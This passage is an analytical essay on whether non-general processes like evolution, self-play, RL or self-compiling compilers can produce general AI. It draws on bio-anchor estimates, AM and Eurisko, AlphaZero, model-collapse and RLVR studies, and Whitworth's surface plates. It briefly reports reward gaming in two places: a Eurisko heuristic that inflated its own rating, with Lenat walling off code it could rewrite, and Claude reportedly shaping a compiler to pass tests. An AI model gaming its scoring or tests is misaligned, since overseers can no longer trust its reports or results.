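The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long, much as birds showed that heavy things could fly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two versions of this argument. The first is that the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever people will solve it by some method. That argument doesn't bear on whether a non-general system could solve it. The second is that a fast enough computer could simulate evolution, in which case the maker would lack general intelligence.

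Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), they have 10²⁴ in total. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. The computer would therefore need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Using cruder and more detailed models of a neuron, they put the range at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

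Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in her 2020 report on when AI might have an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological benchmarks. The largest, the "evolution anchor", was all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, together performing 10²⁵ operations per second (quoted in Sempere 2022, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to around 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

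Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives Cotra's median for the evolution anchor as about 10⁴¹ operations, and notes that Google trained its PaLM language model with 2.5 × 10²⁴, about 40 quadrillion times fewer. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. Another of her benchmarks, the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, had a median of about 10²⁸ after adjustments. The gap between the two medians is roughly the extra computation needed to find a design for a brain, beyond what it takes to educate a brain that already has one.

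In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the anchor by a different method. They started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and assumed that living things turn energy into computation no more efficiently than people do. They got upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations using the efficiency of the human body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the brain, both a little below Cotra's figure.

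Ajeya Cotra's overall forecast, centered on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late, as Scott Alexander argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). The error arose mainly because researchers improved their training methods much faster than she expected, and it had little to do with the evolution anchor. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, points out that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the anchors with his own estimates.

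These computing requirements look prohibitive, partly because natural selection is a very wasteful way to search for intelligence. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and much of the selection is driven by contests between immune systems and parasites. Selection often works against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether the reduction would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from 10³⁷ operations per second, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³², which is still far out of reach, while a reduction of 25 leaves 10¹², which a single graphics card can handle.

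Leaving out parts of evolution also complicates the argument, because someone has to know which parts to leave out. As people streamline the process further, it depends more on their intelligence and gets closer to claim (a), in which people build AGI with the help of tools.

### Only the successes have observers

Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Its members would still find that evolution had produced them. So we can't infer from our existence alone whether evolving intelligence was easy or took extraordinary luck. If it took luck, a simulation of one Earth would almost certainly fail, and the estimates above would be far too low. This selection effect casts doubt on estimates of how often a blind process would produce general intelligence, but not on the claim that it can, since evolution has already done so.

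How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, you should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more planets with people like us, so this assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, regardless of the fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling an empirical question with so little evidence. According to the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who do exist. All of them live where evolution produced intelligence, so your existence favors neither hypothesis, and you have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

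Animals outside our own line of descent provide some evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our ancestors had to evolve it for us to be able to ask the question, but octopuses didn't. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. So did crows. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It is therefore probably not extraordinarily hard for a clever animal to evolve from one with simple nerves. But Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems themselves evolved only once, and no other surviving species has reached the human level. A crow's brain may also be like a chess program, impressive at what it does but impossible to build up into something general.

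Timing provides more evidence, through a model developed by Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson. In this model, a "hard step" is an evolutionary change that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete them before their habitable time T runs out, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ do so by time t. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so people appeared after about 80% of its time had passed. With seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of successful planets would finish as early as ours did, but with fifty, only about one in 70,000 would.

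Our timing is thus good evidence against a long series of lucky steps, although it is consistent with a few steps that were each wildly improbable. The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But we cannot tell from the timing whether most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never lead to human intelligence and that crowds out better kinds, because the timing on the successful planets would look the same either way.

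All this supports Hall. Luck might explain the first nerve cell, but not the many improvements between the hard steps. Ordinary evolution must usually have been able to find the next improvement.

### The world that set the problems

Sempere objects that Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but left out the world they lived in. Rivers, weather and predators already existed for evolution, whereas a computer would have to simulate them. A commenter on Sempere's post made a rough estimate by supposing that the simulated world gets 4 × 10²⁴ operations per second, somewhat less than the brains. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10¹² operations per second for every square of ten meters by ten, or one high-end graphics card per square. Giving every tiny worm its own graphics card instead would take about ten million times as much computation. Nobody in the discussion could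 say how detailed the simulated world would need to be.

An artificial environment for evolving intelligence may not need to resemble nature. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that such an environment would work better if it rewarded abstract reasoning instead of quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. However, a person would then have decided what to reward.

Clune is more concerned with variety than with detail. A program can become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but he writes that "no amount of self-play" in Go will produce one that can drive or write poetry. The game never changes, so once the program has mastered it, it has nothing else to learn. On Earth, organisms kept creating new problems for one another. Gazelles made it possible to live as a cheetah, and cheetahs made it possible to live as a microbe inside a cheetah. Evolution's products thus became inputs to further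 evolution, both as parents and as sources of new tasks. A better explanation of why a chess engine stays narrow may therefore be that it only ever faces chess. Its lack of general intelligence may be as much a result of that limited experience as a cause of its narrowness.

### From Turing's child to Clune's algorithms

Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and "the judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a suitable mutation instead of waiting for one.

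So Turing's plan puts a general intelligence where evolution had none, and it describes people building AGI. Yet he thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict some of its behavior. He also considered whether a learning machine is a contradiction, since a machine's rules are supposed to determine how it will behave whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States. Similarly, in next-word training, one unchanging procedure alters billions of numbers.

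Clune would like to replace the experimenter with what he calls an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn three things that researchers usually design by hand: the layout of the network, the rule by which it learns, and the tasks it learns from. He thinks the third is the hardest. An intelligence test would be useless at the start for choosing which systems to breed. Every bacterium would get zero on an IQ test, so nobody could use the scores to decide which bacteria to keep. Later, the scores could be misleading. Rewarding engineers for devices that heat food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar.

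His group's program POET therefore generates its own tasks. It begins with a simulated walking robot and an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well, the program makes a slightly altered copy of the course and keeps it only if it is not too hard for all the existing robots and not too easy for any of them. The robot that does best on the new course moves there and continues to learn. Sometimes a robot stops improving on its course, and one trained on another course replaces it and does much better. POET produces the sequence of courses itself, but people limited the obstacles to hills, gaps and stumps, so it cannot generate other kinds of task, such as mathematics problems, however long it runs.

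A program able to generate any environment would not have this limit, but it might have far too many to search through. Clune has only tentative ideas about how it should tell which environments are useful. He also expects people to keep supplying some building blocks, such as the type of artificial neuron. Even so, he thought in 2019 that this approach was more likely than hand-building to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure. He added that it could go faster if the program drew on the many tasks already on the internet.

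### Who makes a language model?

The procedure that adjusts a language model's parameters during training can't translate a sentence or write a program. But it produces models that can do both, although nobody programmed in those abilities and the stated goal was only to predict the next word. Whether or not the best of these models are general, they can certainly do a much wider range of tasks than the procedure that made them.

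A defender of the bootstrapping argument can point out that training draws on general intelligence, because people wrote the training text. This is a strong objection, and it makes training a less clear counterexample than evolution, which had no such text to learn from.

Besides knowledge, the text supplied a richer training signal than rewards and punishments can. Turing observed that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, while the next word in a text, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. Natural selection provides an even poorer signal, since an animal's death doesn't show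 which of its genes was at fault.

Text also contains the results of tests people have already done. A cookbook leaves out most of the recipes that failed, so a model can learn what works without repeating the failures. This may partly explain why training PaLM took so much less computation than evolution, though the comparison isn't quite fair because PaLM was not an AGI. A commenter on Sempere's post suggests that training data can stand in for a complex environment using almost no computation. Another objects that recorded data can't show a learner what happens when it tries something new, unless someone has anticipated the attempt and written down what would happen.

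Credit for a language model belongs to its developers, the training procedure and the people who wrote the training text. The writers contributed most of the knowledge, usually without intending to help build a machine. All three were necessary, so there is little point in singling out one as the real maker. The bootstrapping argument depends more on whether the process would still work without the contributions that came from general intelligence.

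DeepMind's AlphaGo started by imitating expert Go players and then improved by playing against itself. The next version learned without the experts' games, though people still wrote the program. But Go has rules that determine who has won, and most of what people do has no such rules. Clune hypothesizes that simulated worlds could replace human examples even for general intelligence. If someone trained a broadly capable system that way, without human text, the objection that people had already put the intelligence into the data would no longer apply. People would still have written the algorithm, which is more help than evolution had.

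## What happens when a system learns from its own outputs

If the bootstrapping argument is right, a non-general system that keeps working on its own outputs should never get beyond its original range. This can be tested, and researchers have built such systems since the 1970s. Some stalled, some got worse with every round, and a few became better than any human at what they did.

### AM and Eurisko

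Douglas Lenat wrote AM in the mid-1970s to do simple mathematical research. He gave it about 100 sketchily defined concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for forming new concepts and judging which were worth pursuing. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising one, and used the concepts it formed to form more. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM took an hour to rediscover hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the unique factorization of numbers into primes.

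*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how one of AM's results led to another. One heuristic had AM define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM found that some factorizations were pairs, and it arrived at the primes by finding which numbers had only such factorizations. Another heuristic had it try old operations on interesting special cases. AM added primes together, found that the sums were the even numbers, and so proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

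AM then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat came to think that it had been altering short Lisp programs, each of which tested whether something fell under a concept, rather than exploring mathematics. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in a program that recognizes sets of sets gives a program that recognizes lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so small changes to a short Lisp program often produced something meaningful. But as AM built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes seldom produced anything useful. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) attributes AM's success to this fit between Lisp and mathematics, which AM had no way to renew.

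Haase found another fault. AM got from lists to numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same token, which made all lists of five items identical. Lenat named the resulting rows of tokens "Numbers". The heuristic responsible never worked again, because it needed lists with some structure and its own products had none. Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to use its products as raw material, a property he called "closure". Closure in this sense keeps a system going, whereas the bootstrapping argument uses the word for what confines a system. A NAND gate has Haase's kind of closure because its output can always feed another gate, which is how copies of it can compute every Boolean function.

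Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also revise its heuristics. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 report, describes the program's best-known success, which came in a war game. Players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It won, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

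Lenat worked alongside the program, so this is a case of people working with a tool, as in claim (a), rather than a narrow program bootstrapping itself past human experts. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

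Eurisko's discoveries were also specific to the game. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most of these discoveries were loopholes with little application to real navies.

Eurisko found loopholes in its own scoring system too. One new heuristic quickly rose to nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko could rewrite any safeguard in its code, so Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it. The battle simulator was a more reliable test, because taking credit for a fleet's design couldn't help the fleet win.

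### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with each result decided by the rules of the game, which it couldn't change. It began by playing at random. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends. The training program then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

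AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. The same method produced superhuman play in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separately trained network for each game.

AlphaZero generated every game it learned from, which shows that a system can improve by studying its own outputs. But Zenil and colleagues point out that the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the network does. If the network overrates a position, AlphaZero will tend to lose from there, and training on those results will correct the estimate.

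Whether this signal is external depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The rules are outside the network but inside the computer. If we count the whole computer as the system, AlphaZero became superhuman without any outside signal. This doesn't refute premise (2) of the bootstrapping argument, because AlphaZero learned from chess moves and produced chess moves. But it shows how much a system can improve within its range, which matters a lot if the range is as wide as text.

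### Copies of copies

A series of models can degenerate when each learns to imitate the one before and nothing checks the outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. They called this degeneration model collapse.

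Suppose a model learns from ten pictures of dogs: six Labradors, three poodles and one Dalmatian. It learns the proportions perfectly, so each picture it generates has a 60% chance of showing a Labrador, 30% a poodle and 10% a Dalmatian. We then train a second model only on ten pictures generated by the first.

The chance that none of the ten shows a Dalmatian is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If that happens, the second model gives Dalmatians a probability of zero, and no later model can bring them back. The chance of losing the poodles in the first round is 3%, and for Labradors about one in 10,000. Rare things, the "tails" of the distribution, therefore tend to disappear first, and unusual ideas would be among them.

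We can measure diversity by the chance that two random pictures show different breeds. At the start this is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Zenil and colleagues show that if each model trains only on N samples from the last, diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per round on average. With ten pictures per round, it falls on average to about 0.49 after one round, 0.19 after ten and 0.003 after fifty. Eventually only one breed is left. It is most likely to be Labradors, but Dalmatians have a 10% chance, because a breed's chances depend only on its current share.

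Larger samples slow this down, and with a million pictures the loss per round is only a millionth. But even an infinite sample wouldn't make the models better because, as Zenil and colleagues point out, the best possible imitation of a model is an exact copy. The bootstrapping argument is strongest here, since a system that only imitates itself can stay the same or drift, and nothing directs the drift toward anything useful.

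Shumailov's models did much better when each generation kept a tenth of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers usually keep their old data. When they added each generation's outputs to all the earlier data, the collapse didn't occur. In the toy example, the second model would train on twenty pictures, the third on thirty, and so on, always including the original Dalmatian. Each new batch also counts for less as the collection grows, so the total loss of diversity averages about 6%, however many rounds there are.

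Even a shrinking share of original data can be enough to correct a system's initial error. In a simple model that ignores sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues show that if original data makes up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the next, then 1/4, and so on, only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 rounds. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error never goes away.

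These replies show that the collapse can be avoided, but the bootstrapping argument requires a system that improves on its data. Mixing in the original pictures can at best restore the original proportions. To do better than that, the system has to select some of its outputs over others.

### Why checking helps

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes very little. Solutions to many problems in mathematics and programming are also easier to check than to find. A program can check a formal proof line by line or run code on test cases, even if it could never have written either.

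A model can use this gap to improve. Suppose it solves a type of problem on 5% of its attempts. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A checker picks out the model's successful solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

A common version of reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same problem. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the average score is 1/8. The successful attempt is 7/8 above the average and each of the others is 1/8 below it, so training makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is.

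### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model up to hundreds of tries per problem and counted the problem as solved if any try was correct. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 tries per problem, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version.

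On this account, reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model. The model becomes more reliable at what it could already do but loses some answers it used to reach occasionally. In one training run, the share of problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems that it had solved on fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 of them, they found at least one sound solution, so lucky guesses don't explain much of the model's success. Their claim that the original models already had the trained models' reasoning is less well supported, because it relies partly on an analysis of answers to just two competition problems.

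Later studies have found similar effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training the model Qwen3-14B raised its first-try success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success within 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. In tests of factual knowledge, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly helped models recall facts they had already stored. One would expect this, since marking an answer wrong doesn't supply the right one.

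Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the best counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a small Qwen model solved nothing in 128 tries. Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because there were no successes to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which helped for only about 100 steps. After they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, then abruptly learned to solve nearly all of them.

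Partial credit helps, as checking a program piece by piece would, because the model doesn't have to get everything right at once. But someone has to write a test that detects partial progress, and in this experiment people wrote it.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller gain on a visual task. A model that never solved mazes with two turns, even in 512 tries, solved about 10% of them after training.

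Evidence from models that use tools is weaker than it first appears. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to look things up and tested it on 100 questions in which the result of one search determined the next. With 64 tries per question, the model solved 77 before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. *KARL* (2026) found that a trained search agent did better with two tries than the original model did with sixteen. The improvement is large, but sixteen tries may not be enough to show what the original could do, since the original models in Yue's study often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up with the trained ones.

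*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million simple games, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, a player should switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games included this switch and then applied reinforcement learning.

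When the switch appeared in one of every 23 such decisions, most runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training made the rare switch rarer because it kept rewarding the key, much as the Dalmatians disappeared from the dog pictures. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning it.

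These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and the threshold of 35 moved when the researchers changed the training method. Still, the result suggests that when a model seems unable to discover something, it often just hasn't had enough tries. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a compatible account of longer training. At first, training favors answers that are already common, which narrows what the model can do. Once these have stabilized, further training can raise the probability of promising answers that were rare.

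Part of the dispute is about what "new ability" means. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible piece of text, so with unlimited tries it would eventually produce any proof or program, and in that sense training never adds anything. But a useless program that prints every string of bits would eventually produce them too. If training raises the chance of a good idea from one in a billion to one in ten, it hardly matters whether we call the ability new.

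A model can also get past the point where every attempt fails more quickly by learning from a teacher that can already solve the problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a model's own success rates to find problems at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they showed it a teacher's reasoning on about 20 of these problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, average success within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could extend the range of problems it could solve by imitating a stronger model. This works well for models that are behind existing ones, but nobody has an AGI to use as a teacher.

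*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward doesn't create abilities by itself but can help create them when combined with search, interaction or new information. This fits AlphaZero, which had search as well as a score. It also fits Sun's puzzles if the partial credit counts as new information.

### Models that set their own problems

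In all these experiments, people chose the problems. AM had chosen its own tasks in the 1970s, as some recent language models do. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. The model had to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fitted a set of examples. It received no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved, and otherwise received more for harder puzzles. A Python interpreter ran the code and checked the answers. Trained without any puzzles written by people, one seven-billion-parameter model improved by about ten percentage points on tests of programming and mathematics.

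*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, does without the interpreter. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Scores on outside tests rose at first, but as the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A majority vote can help when the model's mistakes are scattered, but if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training reinforces that mistake.

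Zenil and colleagues argue that this is the central difficulty for broad self-improvement. The rules of chess never need to improve, but a system that keeps entering new fields needs new ways to judge its work. A scientist studying an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure and which apparent regularities come from a faulty instrument. If the system designs these tests itself, it might design ones that overrate its work, as Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic did.

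The system needs some way to detect its errors. People can supply this correction, but so can experiments and proof checkers. Human data doesn't always supply it, since another million pages of material a model has already learned would add very little.

### How far a signal reaches

What these systems learned was mostly about as broad as the signal that corrected them. AlphaZero's signal and skill both covered one game at a time. Eurisko became expert in the rules of a war game. Zhai's model improved slightly at looking things up, but in mathematics, which its training left out, it solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after training.

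Models sometimes improve at tasks that their training signal didn't cover. The *Absolute Zero* model trained only on programming puzzles, yet it improved more in mathematics than in programming. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera's runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. In both cases the new skill was close to the old one. Sun's models also coped with harder puzzles and new combinations of familiar ones, but they remained weak on puzzles that called for a different kind of solution, which is evidence against their being able to come up with a new theory of intelligence.

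This gives premise (2) of the bootstrapping argument a more useful form. A system that learns from its own outputs can go far beyond its starting point in areas with a reliable way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and perhaps somewhat beyond those areas, but elsewhere it drifts. Whether a non-general system could reach AGI this way then depends on whether there are reliable ways to judge each part of the work, including ways to give partial credit for unfinished ideas.

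Lenat pointed out in 1983 that a discovery program that does its experiments in a simulator can't go beyond the knowledge that went into the simulator. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program may come up with Newton's laws but not Einstein's. A program with a telescope could do better, because Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The program would still have to think of general relativity, but it would have evidence that Newton was wrong.

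## The comparison with tools that people use

Every learning system in the last section depended on people for something, if only the program that trained it. This isn't a problem for people who expect AI to help build AGI, because tools have always depended on people. Nobody thinks a telescope, a lathe or a compiler is intelligent, but astronomers have used telescopes to find moons that no one could see unaided, and toolmakers have used lathes to cut more accurate screws, which they then used to build lathes that cut better screws still. A narrow AI might similarly help people build an AGI.

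This is an argument for claim (a), that tools help people to build AGI, and (a) is consistent with the bootstrapping argument. But the comparison could be taken further, because some processes produce results that are better than any of the tools used. If a workshop with no accurate tools can produce accurate ones, perhaps a process without intelligence can produce intelligence.

### Three rough plates

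The best example comes from the 1830s, when the Manchester toolmaker Joseph Whitworth wanted perfectly flat metal surfaces. Other engineers planed a plate and then ground it, but the results "were never true", he recalled in an account in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*. Checking a plate for flatness normally requires a flat surface to compare it with, and Whitworth didn't have one.

He coated one plate thinly with coloring and rubbed another over it. The color came off in patches that marked the high spots. He scraped these down and tried again until the two plates fitted. This didn't prove that either was flat, because a plate with a slight bulge fits one with a matching hollow. So he added a third plate and worked on all three until every pair fitted.

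A little algebra shows why the third plate matters. At any point, let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above or below perfect flatness. If the first two fit when laid face to face, every bump in one meets an equal hollow in the other, so a + b = 0. Two plates can satisfy this with any curve. If the third plate also fits each of the others, then b + c = 0 and a + c = 0. The first two equations make a and c both equal to −b, so the third gives −2b = 0. All three heights are therefore zero, and the plates are flat.

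The algebra ignores the fact that turning a plate over swaps its left and right sides. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a machinist's web page, describes a shape that passes the comparisons for this reason. Suppose each plate is a shallow saddle, high at two opposite corners and low at the other two. When we turn one over onto another, its high corners land on low ones, so all three plates fit in every pairing even though none of them is flat. Repeating the comparisons with one plate turned by 90 degrees reveals the error, because high corners then meet high corners. A more complicated saddle, with four high and four low sectors alternating around its center, would pass this test too, because it looks the same after a quarter turn. An eighth of a turn would expose it. The page reports an unsuccessful search for such a shape.

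Whitworth's plates became flatter than anything he had used to make them, and he later used flat surfaces in a measuring machine with a theoretical resolution of a millionth of an inch. This shows that a process can be more accurate than its tools. The accuracy came from the comparisons, which revealed errors that nobody could see, and any error they missed would have stayed in the plates.

Whitworth flattened the plates by scraping them. Rubbing them together only showed him where the errors were. A machine could presumably do the scraping, since it only has to remove metal wherever there is color. Realizing that two plates weren't enough was harder, and Whitworth may have learned this from someone else. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, he was following Henry Maudslay, in whose London workshop he had once worked.

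Nobody has a test for minds as good as the third plate is for checking flatness. Three AI systems could check one another's work, but if they share a fault, they will agree despite it, just as three saddle-shaped plates can fit one another. The majority votes that R-Zero used to grade its own mathematics went wrong in much this way.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. *Compiler Quest* compares building such a compiler to a role-playing game. The programmer starts with a primitive compiler "whose only redeeming quality is that it can build itself" and uses it to compile a slightly better one. Each new compiler accepts a more convenient language, which makes the next improvement easier to write.

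Now suppose the programmer stops writing improvements but keeps compiling. The last one was a trick that makes compiled programs run 30% faster.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result knows the trick, but the old compiler didn't, so the result runs at the old speed.
2. That compiler translates the same source code again. The result knows the trick and benefits from it, so it runs 30% faster.
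3. The faster compiler translates the source code a third time and produces exactly the same file as in step 2, because it follows the same rules and started from the same text.

When a compiler repeatedly compiles its own unchanged source code, the output should stop changing after the second round. The build process for GCC, a widely used compiler, uses this as a test. If the second and third files differ, something is broken.

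A compiler that searches for improvements under a time limit, like Yampolskiy's supercompiler, is a small exception. Once it is faster, it can search further in the same time, so it may improve a little more for a few rounds before the gains stop.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to self-compiling compilers in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (*The New Yorker*, March 2021). He argued that such a compiler soon stops getting better, and saw no reason to expect an AI program to be different. He also doubted that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's from 300 to 350. According to Olsen in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the intelligence explosion, which is a separate matter from reaching AGI.

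The blogger cowtrix thinks the compiler analogy is good but that Chiang has misread it. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, he suggests that Chiang's steps are too large. A step from 300 to 301 sounds much easier than one from 300 to 350, and fifty of the smaller steps cover the same distance, but only if they don't shrink. If the first step gains one point and each later step gains 90% as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches ten points.

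His other reply is stronger. Chiang compared running a human-level program a hundred times faster for a year to locking an average programmer in a room for a century. But a person can't attach a second brain, whereas developers can often make a learning system more capable by giving it far more computing power, even if they don't understand the resulting network. A compiler on a faster computer just produces the same file sooner. Training changes what a program does, while recompiling preserves it, so a limit on compilers is little evidence of a limit on learning systems. The reply defeats Chiang's analogy, but it doesn't show that a learning system could use the extra power well without people to choose the data and the tests.

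De Vries gives a different reply in *Until Its Time Comes*. He agrees with Chiang that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of a whole civilization, but he denies that AI works in isolation from it. Researchers and AI systems improve the technology together, using data from everyone who is online. His description may well be right, but it supports only claim (a).

The compiler stalled because nobody wrote new source code, and language models can now write it. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, assessed it for Modular, the company he runs, and called it a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He also thought Claude had made several design choices to pass tests where a person would have looked for a general solution. Willison (2026),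 summarizing the assessment in February, noted that Lattner was generally impressed, though the program was far from production quality.

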